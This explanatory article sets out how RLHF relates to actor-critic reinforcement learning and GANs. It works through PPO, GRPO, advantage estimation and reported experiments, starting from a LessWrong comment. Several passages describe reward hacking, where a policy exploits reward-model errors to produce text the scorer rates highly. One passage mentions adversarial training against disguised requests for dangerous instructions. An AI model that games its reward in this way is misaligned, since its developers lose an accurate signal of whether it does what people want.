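# How preference learning for language models relates to reinforcement learning and adversarial training

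## What are preference learning, actor-critic reinforcement learning and adversarial training?

Large language models are neural networks that continue text. Developers pre-train them on a huge body of existing writing, then tune them to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of this tuning relies on preference learning, in which people compare answers and training moves the model towards the kind they preferred. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), resembles two older designs. Actor-critic reinforcement learning combines one system that chooses actions with another that predicts future reward. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which produces artificial samples, against a discriminator, which classifies samples as artificial or real.

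A comment on the forum LessWrong connects preference learning, actor-critic reinforcement learning and adversarial training. It appears under *Planning in LLMs insights from AlphaGo*, a post that compares language models with DeepMind's Go-playing program, and replies to someone who had brought up generative adversarial networks (GANs) as a way to learn language. The commenter said that GANs for text had never worked and that ordinary training on text is probably too efficient for a GAN to compete with, but that a GAN might still serve as "an additional phase of training, to sharpen a standard LLM". As far as the commenter knew, nobody had tried this, unless one counts preference learning, which can be interpreted as actor-critic reinforcement learning and then as a GAN. The commenter is probably the essayist Gwern, whose *GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned* makes the same argument about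 image GANs. The post probably dates from late 2023, since it mentions current talk of OpenAI's Q* and Google's Gemini.

The commenter makes a formal claim and a related practical guess. Either could be right without the other, since two training methods can share their equations and still behave very differently on real text. The commenter dismissed a proof that text GANs reduce to ordinary likelihood training for a similar reason, saying that with enough abstraction "you can make anything equivalent to anything". The same doubt applies to the chain linking preference learning to GANs, and testing it requires exact definitions.

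### A language model as a policy

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

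The letter π comes from reinforcement learning, where it stands for a policy, which gives each possible action a probability in each state. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) applies these terms to language models. The state is the prompt plus every token generated so far, and the action is the next token. Appending that token produces the next state. Users' prompts are the starting states, and a reward function scores the output.

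Text generation is an unusual reinforcement learning problem. Once a model emits a token, the next state is certain, unlike the position of a cup after a robot pushes it, so all the randomness after the prompt comes from the policy's own sampling. The set of actions is also enormous. Chaudhari and colleagues give the example of LLaMA, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. That allows about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible responses of a hundred tokens, nearly all of them gibberish, so reinforcement learning from a random start would almost never find a sentence worth rewarding. Pre-training makes the search feasible because the policy already puts most of its probability on readable text.

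A coarser description treats the entire response as one action. The policy gets a prompt, produces a response, receives a reward, and the episode ends. Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of one-step problem a bandit. Both descriptions fit the same model and samples, but the coarser one has no intermediate states, which leaves little for a critic to estimate.

### The three stages of RLHF

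Pre-training maximises the probability that the model assigns to its training text. That makes it good at predicting what people write, which is a different goal from helping the user. Chaudhari and colleagues call this an objective mismatch and point out that for many tasks nobody can write down the right objective to train on. They give the example of humour, because there is no formula for whether a joke is funny. People can, however, write a funny answer or say which of two answers is funnier, and RLHF uses both abilities.

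OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) set out the version of preference learning for language models that later work took as its template. The resulting models were called InstructGPT. The developers started with GPT-3, a pre-trained model, and trained it on demonstrations, which were responses written by hired labelers. This stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is imitation. It uses the same loss as pre-training, the negative log-probability of each token in the demonstrated response. After one pass through the demonstrations, the loss on held-out examples began to rise, the usual sign of overfitting, but further passes kept improving the model's ratings from human judges. So even during SFT, which optimises likelihood, human preference could improve while likelihood on held-out examples got worse.

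The next stage fits a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes an open framework for this kind of training, gives the usual construction: take the SFT model, remove the final layer that turns its internal state into token probabilities, and train what remains to output a scalar. The training data are comparisons. For some prompt x, a person preferred response y_w (the winner) to response y_l (the loser). To turn such choices into scores one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

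P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal rewards, the model predicts an even split. A lead of 1 corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons and a lead of 2 to winning 88%. Training minimises the negative log of the probability that the formula gives to the choices people actually made:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

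This is logistic regression on the difference between two scores. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these differences unchanged, so the data do not determine that constant. A reward of 4 therefore means little unless it is compared with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

Reward modelling also requires more assumptions than imitation does. SFT copies behaviour that people approve of without representing why they approve, while RLHF infers an objective from their choices and then optimises it. Chaudhari and colleagues note that this assumes that what people want takes the form of a numerical reward and that a neural network can approximate it. Comparisons cover a tiny part of the possible responses, so the network has to extrapolate to most of what the policy might produce.

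The last stage is reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the scores. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. Left to itself, the process would exploit whatever errors the reward model contains, a failure known as reward hacking. The developers therefore charged the policy for moving away from the SFT model, and the full objective is

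J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here E is the average over prompts and over responses drawn from π, and π_ref is the reference model, normally the SFT model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over responses from π. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as π favours responses that π_ref considers unlikely. The coefficient β sets the price. Because the probability of a response is a product over tokens, its logarithm is a sum, and the developers could charge the penalty token by token. (The final InstructGPT models also mixed in some gradient from the original pre-training data, with its own coefficient.)

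This objective has an exact solution. For a fixed prompt, write r as β · log exp(r/β) and fold it into the logarithm of the KL term. With Z(x) for the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) over all responses, the objective becomes

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π_opt ), where π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The term with Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π_opt. This is the reference model with the probability of each response multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The undetermined constant in the reward does not affect the best policy because it cancels in the rescaling.

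In an invented case with only two possible responses, the reference model gives a 90% probability to a dull answer with reward 0 and 10% to a good one with reward 2. The optimal policy gives the good answer 45% at β = 1 and 86% at β = 0.5, and this share approaches 100% as β approaches zero. With real text, nobody can compute Z because it sums over more responses than any computer could list, so developers approach the optimum by sampling and making small updates.

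Another remark in the LessWrong thread is that RLHF only raises the probability of outputs the model could already produce. The formula shows that this is strictly true of the optimum, since a response with probability zero under π_ref keeps probability zero. But this restriction is weak, because a language model gives almost no sequence a probability of exactly zero, and exp(r/β) can be a very large factor. In practice, RLHF is limited by which responses are sampled, because the algorithm can only reinforce those.

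### Policy gradients, actors and critics

To raise the expected reward one needs its gradient, the direction in which to nudge the model's parameters. The difficulty is that the parameters affect the reward only through which responses come out. The expected reward is the sum of π(y | x) · r(x, y) over all responses. Its gradient contains ∇π, and since ∇π = π · ∇log π, the sum turns back into an average over samples:

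∇ E[ r(x, y) ] = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

This is the policy gradient, and the simplest algorithm that follows it is Ronald Williams's REINFORCE (1992). REINFORCE samples responses from the current policy, computes the direction that would make each one more probable, multiplies that direction by the response's reward, and moves the parameters along the average. SFT follows the same direction, ∇ log π(y | x), but for responses that people wrote, all weighted equally. Because the policy gradient needs samples from the current policy, its data must be what is called on-policy. The reward can come from a neural network, a unit test or a person pressing a button, since the method never uses the reward's derivative.

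The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Suppose two sampled responses to an easy prompt score 7 and 9. REINFORCE raises the probability of both, the better one slightly more, and needs many samples for the difference to show. Subtracting a baseline from the reward helps. The baseline can be any number that does not depend on the response, and the average gradient stays the same because probabilities always sum to one, which makes the average of ∇ log π zero. With a baseline of 8, the two responses get weights of −1 and +1, so even a single update favors the better response over the worse one.

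The natural baseline is the reward one should have expected. Reinforcement learning formalises this as the value function V(s), the average reward still to come when the policy continues from state s. For text, s is a prompt with an unfinished response. The advantage of a token is how much better things turn out on average after choosing it than V(s) predicted:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the average reward to come after taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. If a half-written proof is heading for a reward of 0.3 on average, and one further line lifts the expectation to 0.8, that line has an advantage of 0.5, and training makes its tokens more likely.

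Nobody knows V exactly, so a common solution is to train another network to predict it. That network is the critic, the policy is the actor, and a method that uses both is an actor-critic method. V changes as the policy changes, so the critic has to keep learning too. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the critic and uses the average reward of several responses to the same prompt as the baseline.

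A reward model defines what counts as good, using information from people. A critic forecasts what the current policy will earn under that definition, and it learns from the policy's own results. The two are easy to confuse because both are usually language models with a scalar output, and *OpenRLHF* recommends starting the critic from the reward model's weights to give training a stable beginning. Replacing the critic with another baseline leaves the objective unchanged, though the updates may get noisier, whereas replacing the reward model changes what the policy is trained to do. *Planning in LLMs insights from AlphaGo* blurs this distinction when it matches RLHF's reward model with AlphaGo's value network. The value network predicted the winner from an unfinished position, which makes it a critic. AlphaGo needed no reward model because the rules of Go determine who has won.

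### Generative adversarial networks

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed GANs in 2014, and for several years they were the leading method for generating images. Let p be the distribution of real data and q the distribution of the generator's output. The discriminator D assigns each sample y a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that y is real. Both networks train on one quantity:

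V(D, q) = E over y from p [ log D(y) ] + E over y from q [ log(1 − D(y)) ]

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. For a fixed generator one can work out the best discriminator sample by sample. The contribution of a particular y is p(y) · log D(y) + q(y) · log(1 − D(y)), and setting its derivative with respect to D(y) to zero gives

D(y) = p(y) / ( p(y) + q(y) )

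If a phrase is three times as common in the real data as in the generator's output, the optimal discriminator assigns it a 0.75 probability of being real. Substituting this discriminator into V gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between p and q, a measure of distance that is zero only when the two are equal. The generator's best outcome is therefore q = p, where the discriminator returns ½ for every input and the generator can learn nothing more from it.

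At that fixed point, a GAN reproduces its reference data but does not surpass them, whereas the RLHF optimum deliberately moves away from π_ref towards what the reward favours. The proposal to sharpen a language model therefore depends on training being imperfect, and in that case it has some merit. Likelihood training heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to anything that occurs in the data, so a model of limited capacity spreads its probability widely, over some bad samples as well as good ones. *GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned* counts the opposite bias among the advantages of GANs, which tend to produce good samples from most of the distribution but miss some of it. That tradeoff might be acceptable for a chatbot.

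Theory also assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum for every generator. In practice, training alternates small steps on two changing networks, and it can oscillate or collapse onto a few outputs. The same essay quotes the researcher Tom Goldstein, who blames this instability for the displacement of GANs by diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. Gwern disagrees, because GANs have trained stably on large datasets. BigGAN, a large image model from 2018, became more stable when trained on 300 million images instead of about a million, and an amateur group that included Gwern trained GANs on some 110 million mixed images without the expected breakdown. However, a bug lowered the quality of the group's BigGAN version, and the group stopped well before convergence. Its runs are therefore evidence about the stability of GANs on images, but little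 evidence about quality.

In an image GAN, the generator outputs a grid of continuous pixel values. One can compute how the discriminator's output would change if a pixel were slightly brighter, and the chain rule carries that derivative back through the pixel to the generator's parameters. Every sample therefore yields a detailed set of corrections. With text, a program draws a discrete token from the generator's probabilities and passes it to the discriminator. If the probability of "cat" moves from 0.600 to 0.601, the drawn word will nearly always stay the same, and occasionally it will jump to a different one, with no intermediate words. The derivative through the draw is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so the discriminator's gradient can't get past the draw to the generator.

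The generator can still be trained by treating the discriminator's output as a reward and using the policy gradient, which does not require the reward's derivative. The generator is then a policy, updated by the same formula as in RLHF. Early text GANs used this method. Smooth approximations to sampling also exist, but they mean training on inputs that are not quite text. RLHF needs reinforcement learning for the same reason, because the reward model is also a differentiable network whose gradient cannot pass through the sampling step.

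The text generator gets much less information than the image generator, which receives a correction for every pixel. The text generator receives one number for a whole response, with no indication of which words earned it. This weakens one argument for the LessWrong proposal, which is that a simple adversarial loss works well for tuning a diffusion model into a single-step generator. Diffusion models produce continuous images, so the discriminator's full gradient reaches them. A language model would have to learn from the poorer signal, and the commenter named the inefficiency of reinforcement learning as a likely reason text GANs failed.

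### Three meanings of "adversarial"

In a GAN, the adversary is a discriminator that trains alongside the generator and evaluates its outputs by a standard based on reference data. The LessWrong comment refers to adversarial training in this sense.

In robustness research, adversarial training means searching for the prompt on which the model does worst, such as a disguised request that gets it to give dangerous instructions, and then training the model to behave well on that prompt. Formally, researchers minimise, over the model's parameters, the maximum loss over a set of allowed inputs. The adversary can be a person, another language model or an optimisation procedure. The criterion for a bad response stays fixed throughout, and the method does not require reference data.

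The boundary is blurred because a reward model also takes inputs, which are the policy's responses. A policy optimised hard against a fixed reward model is in effect searching for inputs on which that model errs. The LessWrong thread gives an extreme example, in which a new model is trained from scratch using only an existing model's scores. The new model would probably drift into some specific gibberish that the existing model rates highly. Reward hacking is thus an unintended adversarial attack, and the KL penalty restrains it by lowering the reward for strange text.

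The remaining sense is self-play, in which a model competes against a copy of itself. AlphaGo's developers first trained a policy to imitate expert moves, then improved it with REINFORCE in games against randomly chosen earlier versions, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. *Planning in LLMs insights from AlphaGo* reports that this policy, without any look-ahead search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. In self-play, the opponent keeps the games difficult by growing stronger at the same rate as the learner, while the rules of Go determine who wins. Open-ended text has no such rules, and a commenter in the thread raised the resulting problem for any scheme in which a model trains on its own output, asking "where does improvement come from?" If two copies of a language model argue, someone or something outside the pair has to decide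 which one won.

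## Is RLHF actor-critic reinforcement learning?

RLHF is actor-critic reinforcement learning when developers run it with PPO, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, because PPO trains a value network alongside the policy. With GRPO or plain REINFORCE, RLHF can keep the same reward model and goal, but it has no critic. DPO trains on comparisons, also without a value network, although one can interpret its policy as a Q-function. The LessWrong commenter's first link, from preference learning to actor-critic methods, therefore holds only for algorithms that train a critic.

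RLVR uses the same algorithms but replaces the reward model with a verifier, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 3* of a course on RLHF. Much of the recent evidence about critics comes from RLVR on mathematics problems, so applying it to preference tuning requires some caution.

### The reward model is not the critic

The reward model scores finished responses, and the critic predicts the score the policy will get from a partial one. Suppose a half-written solution contains an arithmetic error. Its value is high for a policy that usually corrects its errors, because that policy still has a good chance of finishing correctly, and close to zero for a policy that never checks its work. The reward for a given finished solution doesn't depend on which policy wrote it.

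The critic and the reward model also require different tests. Researchers can test a critic by having the policy finish the same partial response many times and comparing the average reward with the critic's estimate. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) did this with 256 continuations from each reasoning step. Sampling from the policy cannot show whether a reward model is right, because that depends on what people prefer.

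Confusing the reward model with the critic can make a training run fail. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, examined the common practice, which *OpenRLHF* also recommends, of starting the critic from the reward model's weights. When they trained models this way to write a long chain of thought (extended reasoning before the final answer), the responses soon became much shorter and scores on competition mathematics fell.

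Yuan and colleagues traced the collapse to a mismatch between what the reward model and the critic learn. A reward model learns to score complete responses, at the end-of-text token. It tends to give unfinished responses low scores, which rise as the text nears completion. If PPO treats those scores as forecasts, the response seems to improve with every token. These false gains add up over the rest of the response, so the earliest tokens get the most undeserved credit. The reward in these runs came from a verifier with no evident bias toward short answers, so they attributed the shrinking responses to the critic's error.

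Their remedy, value pretraining, keeps the policy fixed while the critic learns to predict the actual final rewards of the policy's responses. Policy training begins only after this step.

### One step of PPO

A PPO step starts by sampling responses from the policy for a batch of prompts and recording the probability the policy gave each sampled token. The policy at the time of sampling is called π_old.

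The reward model then scores each finished response. That score arrives at the last token, while the KL penalty applies at every token, so the reward at position t is

r_t = −β · log( π(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t) ), with r(x, y) added at the last token

If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25, the penalty at β = 0.1 lowers the reward by about 0.07. When the policy gives a token a lower probability than the reference model does, the reward rises slightly instead, but on average these adjustments never increase the reward.

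Next, the critic predicts a value at each position, and the algorithm combines the predictions with the rewards to get an advantage for each token. The policy then takes a few gradient steps on the same batch. After the first of these, the policy no longer matches the one that wrote the responses, so PPO tracks the ratio

ρ_t = π(y_t | s_t) / π_old(y_t | s_t)

and maximises the average over tokens of

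min( ρ_t · A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t )

The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε = 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy generated it. If the token's advantage is positive, the objective increases until the probability reaches 0.12 and then stays constant, so the gradient for that token becomes zero. If the advantage is negative, the gradient becomes zero once the probability falls to 0.08. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, a token whose probability has moved in the wrong direction still gets its full gradient.

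The program also updates the critic to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. It then discards the batch and samples a new one.

This procedure uses two older policies, which Lambert warns against confusing. The snapshot π_old changes with each batch and limits the size of a single update, while the reference model π_ref stays fixed and limits how far the policy can move over all of training.

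RLHF with a critic takes a lot of memory. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) count up to four models loaded at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate that the critic and its optimiser take up 112 gigabytes when the policy has 7 billion parameters.

### Generalised advantage estimation

The reward model gives one score at the end, but PPO needs an advantage for every token. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) starts from the one-step surprise, which is how far the forecast moved when the policy added a token, plus any reward paid at that token:

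δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

After the last token there is nothing left to earn, so the next value counts as zero. The advantage adds up the surprises from that token onwards and gives less weight to those further away:

A_t = δ_t + λ · δ_{t+1} + λ² · δ_{t+2} + …

The general formula also discounts later rewards, but language-model training usually omits the discount. For example, a response might have four tokens, a final reward of 1 and no KL penalty. The critic makes one prediction before each token, and these are, in order, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8.

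| Token | Predicted value before it | Advantage, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.46 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

At λ = 1, the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, and each advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. The critic then acts only as a baseline, so its errors add noise to the updates but don't change their average.

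At λ = 0, each token gets credit only for the change in the critic's forecast. Using predictions in place of outcomes is called bootstrapping. It removes the noise from whatever the policy wrote later, but it makes the updates depend on the critic being right. With λ = 1, training makes the second token more likely because the response ended well, while with λ = 0 it makes that token less likely because the forecast dropped from 0.5 to 0.4. If the critic was right, the λ = 0 update discourages a mistake that the rest of the response repaired, but if the critic was wrong, it discourages a good token.

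Some writers tie the name "actor-critic" to bootstrapping, and Ahmadian and colleagues describe actor-critic algorithms that way. On that stricter usage, PPO at λ = 1 hardly qualifies, even though it trains a value network. Without clipping, it is REINFORCE with a learned baseline, which Ahmadian and colleagues call vanilla policy gradient.

### Tokens and whole responses as actions

Whether the action is a token or the whole response makes less difference than one might expect. When REINFORCE treats the response as one action, it multiplies every token's gradient by the same number, the reward minus a baseline. A token-by-token algorithm that gives every token the same advantage makes exactly the same update. The two views come apart when tokens get different weights, and supplying those weights is the critic's job. (Per-token KL costs also make a small difference, because a token-level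 method does not charge a token for costs that came before it.)

Ahmadian and colleagues argue for treating the whole response as a single action, since people's preferences concern complete answers and the reward model gives no real reward for half a sentence. They conclude that this bandit formulation loses nothing.

Kazemnejad and colleagues argue the opposite for reasoning problems. They estimated how much each step of a solution changed the chance of a correct answer and found that most steps changed it little or not at all. If one step contains the decisive insight, using a single advantage for the whole response rewards the steps that contributed little just as much. It also rewards mistakes in a solution that later corrected them. These errors average out with enough samples, so the disagreement is about how many samples are practical to use in training.

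### Baselines without a critic

Suppose a policy answers the same problem four times and earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, 0.5, from each reward, leaving 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. It then divides by the standard deviation, also 0.5, to get advantages of 1, −1, −1 and 1. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. According to *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026), GRPO differs from PPO only in how it builds the advantage.

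REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) calculates each response's advantage by subtracting a baseline, the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, from its reward. If two of four responses succeed with a reward of 1 and two fail with a reward of 0, the baseline for a successful response is one third, so its advantage is about 0.67. The baseline for a failed response is two thirds, so its advantage is about −0.67. Leaving out the response's own reward keeps the baseline independent of the response, so the gradient estimate stays correct on average.

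GRPO subtracts the average reward of the whole group, including the response's own reward. For a group of G responses, this gives exactly (1 − 1/G) times the leave-one-out advantage. In the example, 0.5 is three quarters of 0.67. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) shows that including the response's own reward changes the length of the update but not its direction.

Dividing by the standard deviation, which varies from prompt to prompt, makes GRPO give extra weight to prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. If 8 of 16 responses are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1. If only one of 16 is correct, the standard deviation is 0.24 and the correct one gets 3.9. Dr. GRPO, a variant, omits this division. In either version, a prompt whose responses all get the same reward contributes nothing, whereas PPO can still learn from a single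 response by comparing its reward with the critic's prediction.

In these methods, the group average is a rough substitute for a critic because it estimates the value of the prompt. But the methods don't estimate values for partial responses, and they have no value network to apply what it learned from one prompt to the next.

### Critics in preference tuning

Ahmadian and colleagues tested how much of PPO is needed for preference tuning. They trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, Pythia and Llama, to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful, harmless conversations. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with reference answers from the datasets. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred each method's answer.

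| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE, running average as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient, learned baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The middle rows are the most informative. Vanilla policy gradient trains a network to predict a baseline for every token, while REINFORCE subtracts a single running average of past rewards. The network did no better than the running average on any of the three tests.

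The poor results for PPO are harder to interpret. On the Llama dialogue task, its responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO. Responses that short probably mean something went wrong in training, so a bad run may account for part of the 32-point gap. The drop in length resembles the collapse that Yuan and colleagues later described, but nobody has shown that the two had the same cause.

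Ahmadian and colleagues also varied λ within PPO and found that reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as λ decreased towards 0. Clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time, and removing it did no harm. They attribute both results to pre-training. A robot controller that starts from random behaviour needs protection from erratic updates, but a tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens. Its gradients are therefore less erratic, so bootstrapping adds error for little benefit.

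The experiment used an AI judge and didn't test whether the policies had begun to exploit the reward model. The answers were also short. A sixty-token reply contains few decisions whose effects are worth estimating separately, so there was little opportunity for a critic to improve the results.

### Why value networks fail at long reasoning

The critic has a larger role in mathematics, and Kazemnejad and colleagues tested how well it works there. They fine-tuned two models, DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B, on school-level and competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. They tuned PPO extensively, then used the same settings for their own method, VinePPO, which replaces only the value network. To estimate the value of a partial solution, VinePPO samples nine continuations from the policy and averages their rewards. This is easy with text because a program can restart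 a response from any point, which isn't possible with a physical robot.

VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both sets of problems. It generates many more tokens, so each round of training took up to twice as long as with PPO for the larger model and up to five times as long for the smaller one. Even so, on the same hardware, it reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time PPO took with the larger model and one third with the smaller.

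The value network's predictions help explain the gap. The researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same point in a solution and checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the best one. For most of training, it did little better than chance. Yet it explained 70% to 90% of the variance in returns, which by the usual measure means it was well trained. These findings can both hold if the critic mostly learned to tell easy problems from hard ones, which would account for most of the variance but wouldn't help it choose between two next steps for the same problem. The critic's errors also grew later in the solution, where the text was less like its training data.

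These results are evidence against learned critics and in favour of judging individual steps. They also suggest that GRPO did so well without a critic because the one it dropped had provided little useful detail.

Yuan and colleagues also found a fault in how the critic learns. PPO implementations often use λ = 0.95, a value that came from simulated robots and video games, for both the critic's training targets and the policy's advantages. A reward at the end of the text then loses 5% of its strength with each token it travels back, leaving 0.6% after 100 tokens. A chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, so the critic learns about the early ones almost entirely from its own estimates at later ones. Yuan and colleagues therefore set λ = 1 for the critic and kept 0.95 for the policy. Together with value pretraining, this raised the score on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics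 Examination (AIME) from 5.6 to 49.0.

*VAPO* (2025), also from ByteDance, went further and tied the policy's λ to the length of the response:

λ = 1 − 1/(α · length)

With α fixed, the real outcome keeps roughly the same minimum weight regardless of response length. Starting from the Qwen2.5-32B model, VAPO scored 60.4 on the 2024 AIME, about ten points above DAPO, a leading method without a critic. But VAPO combined seven changes, including some from DAPO and one from GRPO, sampling several responses per prompt. The scores for the other methods came from earlier reports. The result shows that a critic can work on long reasoning once developers have fixed its flaws, but not how many of the ten points came from the critic.

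### PPO and GRPO under the same conditions

By 2026, practice had split over whether to use a learned critic. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the critic as often unnecessary for language models, but reports that PPO is still the dominant choice for training agents, which act over many turns. Wei and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons disagreed partly because each used a single batch size. They ran PPO and GRPO with the same policy objective and varied the number of responses used for each update. Of their more than 1,200 training runs, 96 used language models and the rest used small simulated control tasks.

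They also varied how heavily PPO relied on its critic, using VAPO's formula for λ. The real outcome has almost no weight in the advantage of a long response's first token at α = 0.1, and a weight of about 14% at α = 0.5. The table gives average test scores, in per cent, for a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics and a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks done by typing commands into a terminal.

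| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | not tested | 33.8 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | not tested | 37.5 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | not tested | 39.1 |

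PPO's critic helped when there were few responses. With large batches, GRPO matched PPO and outperformed the version that relied most on its critic. On the terminal tasks, which could take up to 64 turns, GRPO needed a larger batch to match PPO.

Wei and colleagues explain the pattern by asking how closely an estimated gradient points in the true direction. They measure this with the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they agree perfectly:

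expected cosine ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

B is the number of responses, ν measures the noise, and c is the best cosine the method could reach with unlimited samples. Bootstrapping from a critic tends to lower ν, but the critic's errors also lower c. In a hypothetical example, PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 responses, PPO's cosine is 0.57 and GRPO's is 0.30. The two are equal at 1,500 responses, and by 10,000 PPO's has levelled off at 0.80 while GRPO's has reached 0.95.

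Longer tasks raise the crossing point because one final reward has to cover more actions. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, GRPO's noise measure rose from 144 to 4,032 as episodes grew from 5 actions to 200. The researchers measured these quantities only in the control tasks, so the explanation is plausible but untested for language models.

On the control tasks, PPO at λ = 1, where the critic is only a baseline, scored almost the same as PPO with light bootstrapping at every batch size. Most of the critic's benefit on these tasks seems to have come from its use as a baseline, which the stricter definition of actor-critic excludes.

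Neither PPO nor GRPO consistently used less computation. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 responses per update roughly matched GRPO with 512, while using an estimated 91 GPU-hours to GRPO's 342. The estimate leaves out about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which several runs shared. Counting all of it toward this run brings PPO to about 141, still less than half of GRPO's figure. At 2,048 responses per update, however, GRPO matched PPO's scores with 18% to 29% less computation.

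We can be less confident in the terminal comparison than in the mathematics one, because it used one training run per setting instead of three. The critics also had access to information hidden from the policy, such as the tests used to grade the task. In mathematics, a critic without such information did about as well, but Wei and colleagues did not repeat that check for the terminal.

Generating attempts took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU time on the terminal tasks, not counting the computers that ran the commands. As attempts become longer and more expensive, developers have more reason to spend compute on a critic that can learn more from each one.

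## How are GANs related to actor-critic methods and inverse reinforcement learning?

The LessWrong comment links preference learning to GANs through actor-critic methods. A GAN is equivalent to a modified actor-critic method, but only in an odd environment where the actor's actions don't affect its reward. GANs are more closely connected to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations of good behaviour. GAN training is the same procedure as one inverse reinforcement learning algorithm if the discriminator can use the exact probability that the generator gives each sample.

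### GANs as actor-critic learning

In *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, Pfau and Vinyals (2016) start from the observation that in both designs, only the evaluating network learns directly from outside information (rewards for a critic, real samples for a discriminator).

They then describe an environment in which actor-critic learning almost becomes a GAN. The actor sets every pixel of an image, and the environment randomly displays either that image or a real one. The reward is 1 if the displayed image is real and 0 if it came from the actor. Nothing carries over to the next round, so the problem is stateless.

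The critic learns to predict the reward from the displayed image. If both kinds of image are equally likely to appear, the best prediction for an image y is the chance that y is real, p(y) / ( p(y) + q(y) ). This is the formula for the optimal discriminator of a GAN.

A few changes make the match exact:

- The actor has to be blind to what the environment displays. Actors normally observe the state, and this one could then simply copy the real image.
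- The critic trains with the cross-entropy loss of a GAN discriminator, in place of the usual squared error. Accurate predictions minimise either loss.
- The gradient that reaches the actor needs an extra scaling factor, because a generator follows the gradient of the discriminator's loss, while an actor follows the gradient of the predicted value.
- The actor skips its update whenever the environment displays a real image.

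The reward depends only on the environment's random pick. The actor's expected reward is 0.5 whatever image it generates, so the true policy gradient is zero. But the critic learns only from the displayed images and their rewards, which show how the two are correlated but not what causes the rewards.

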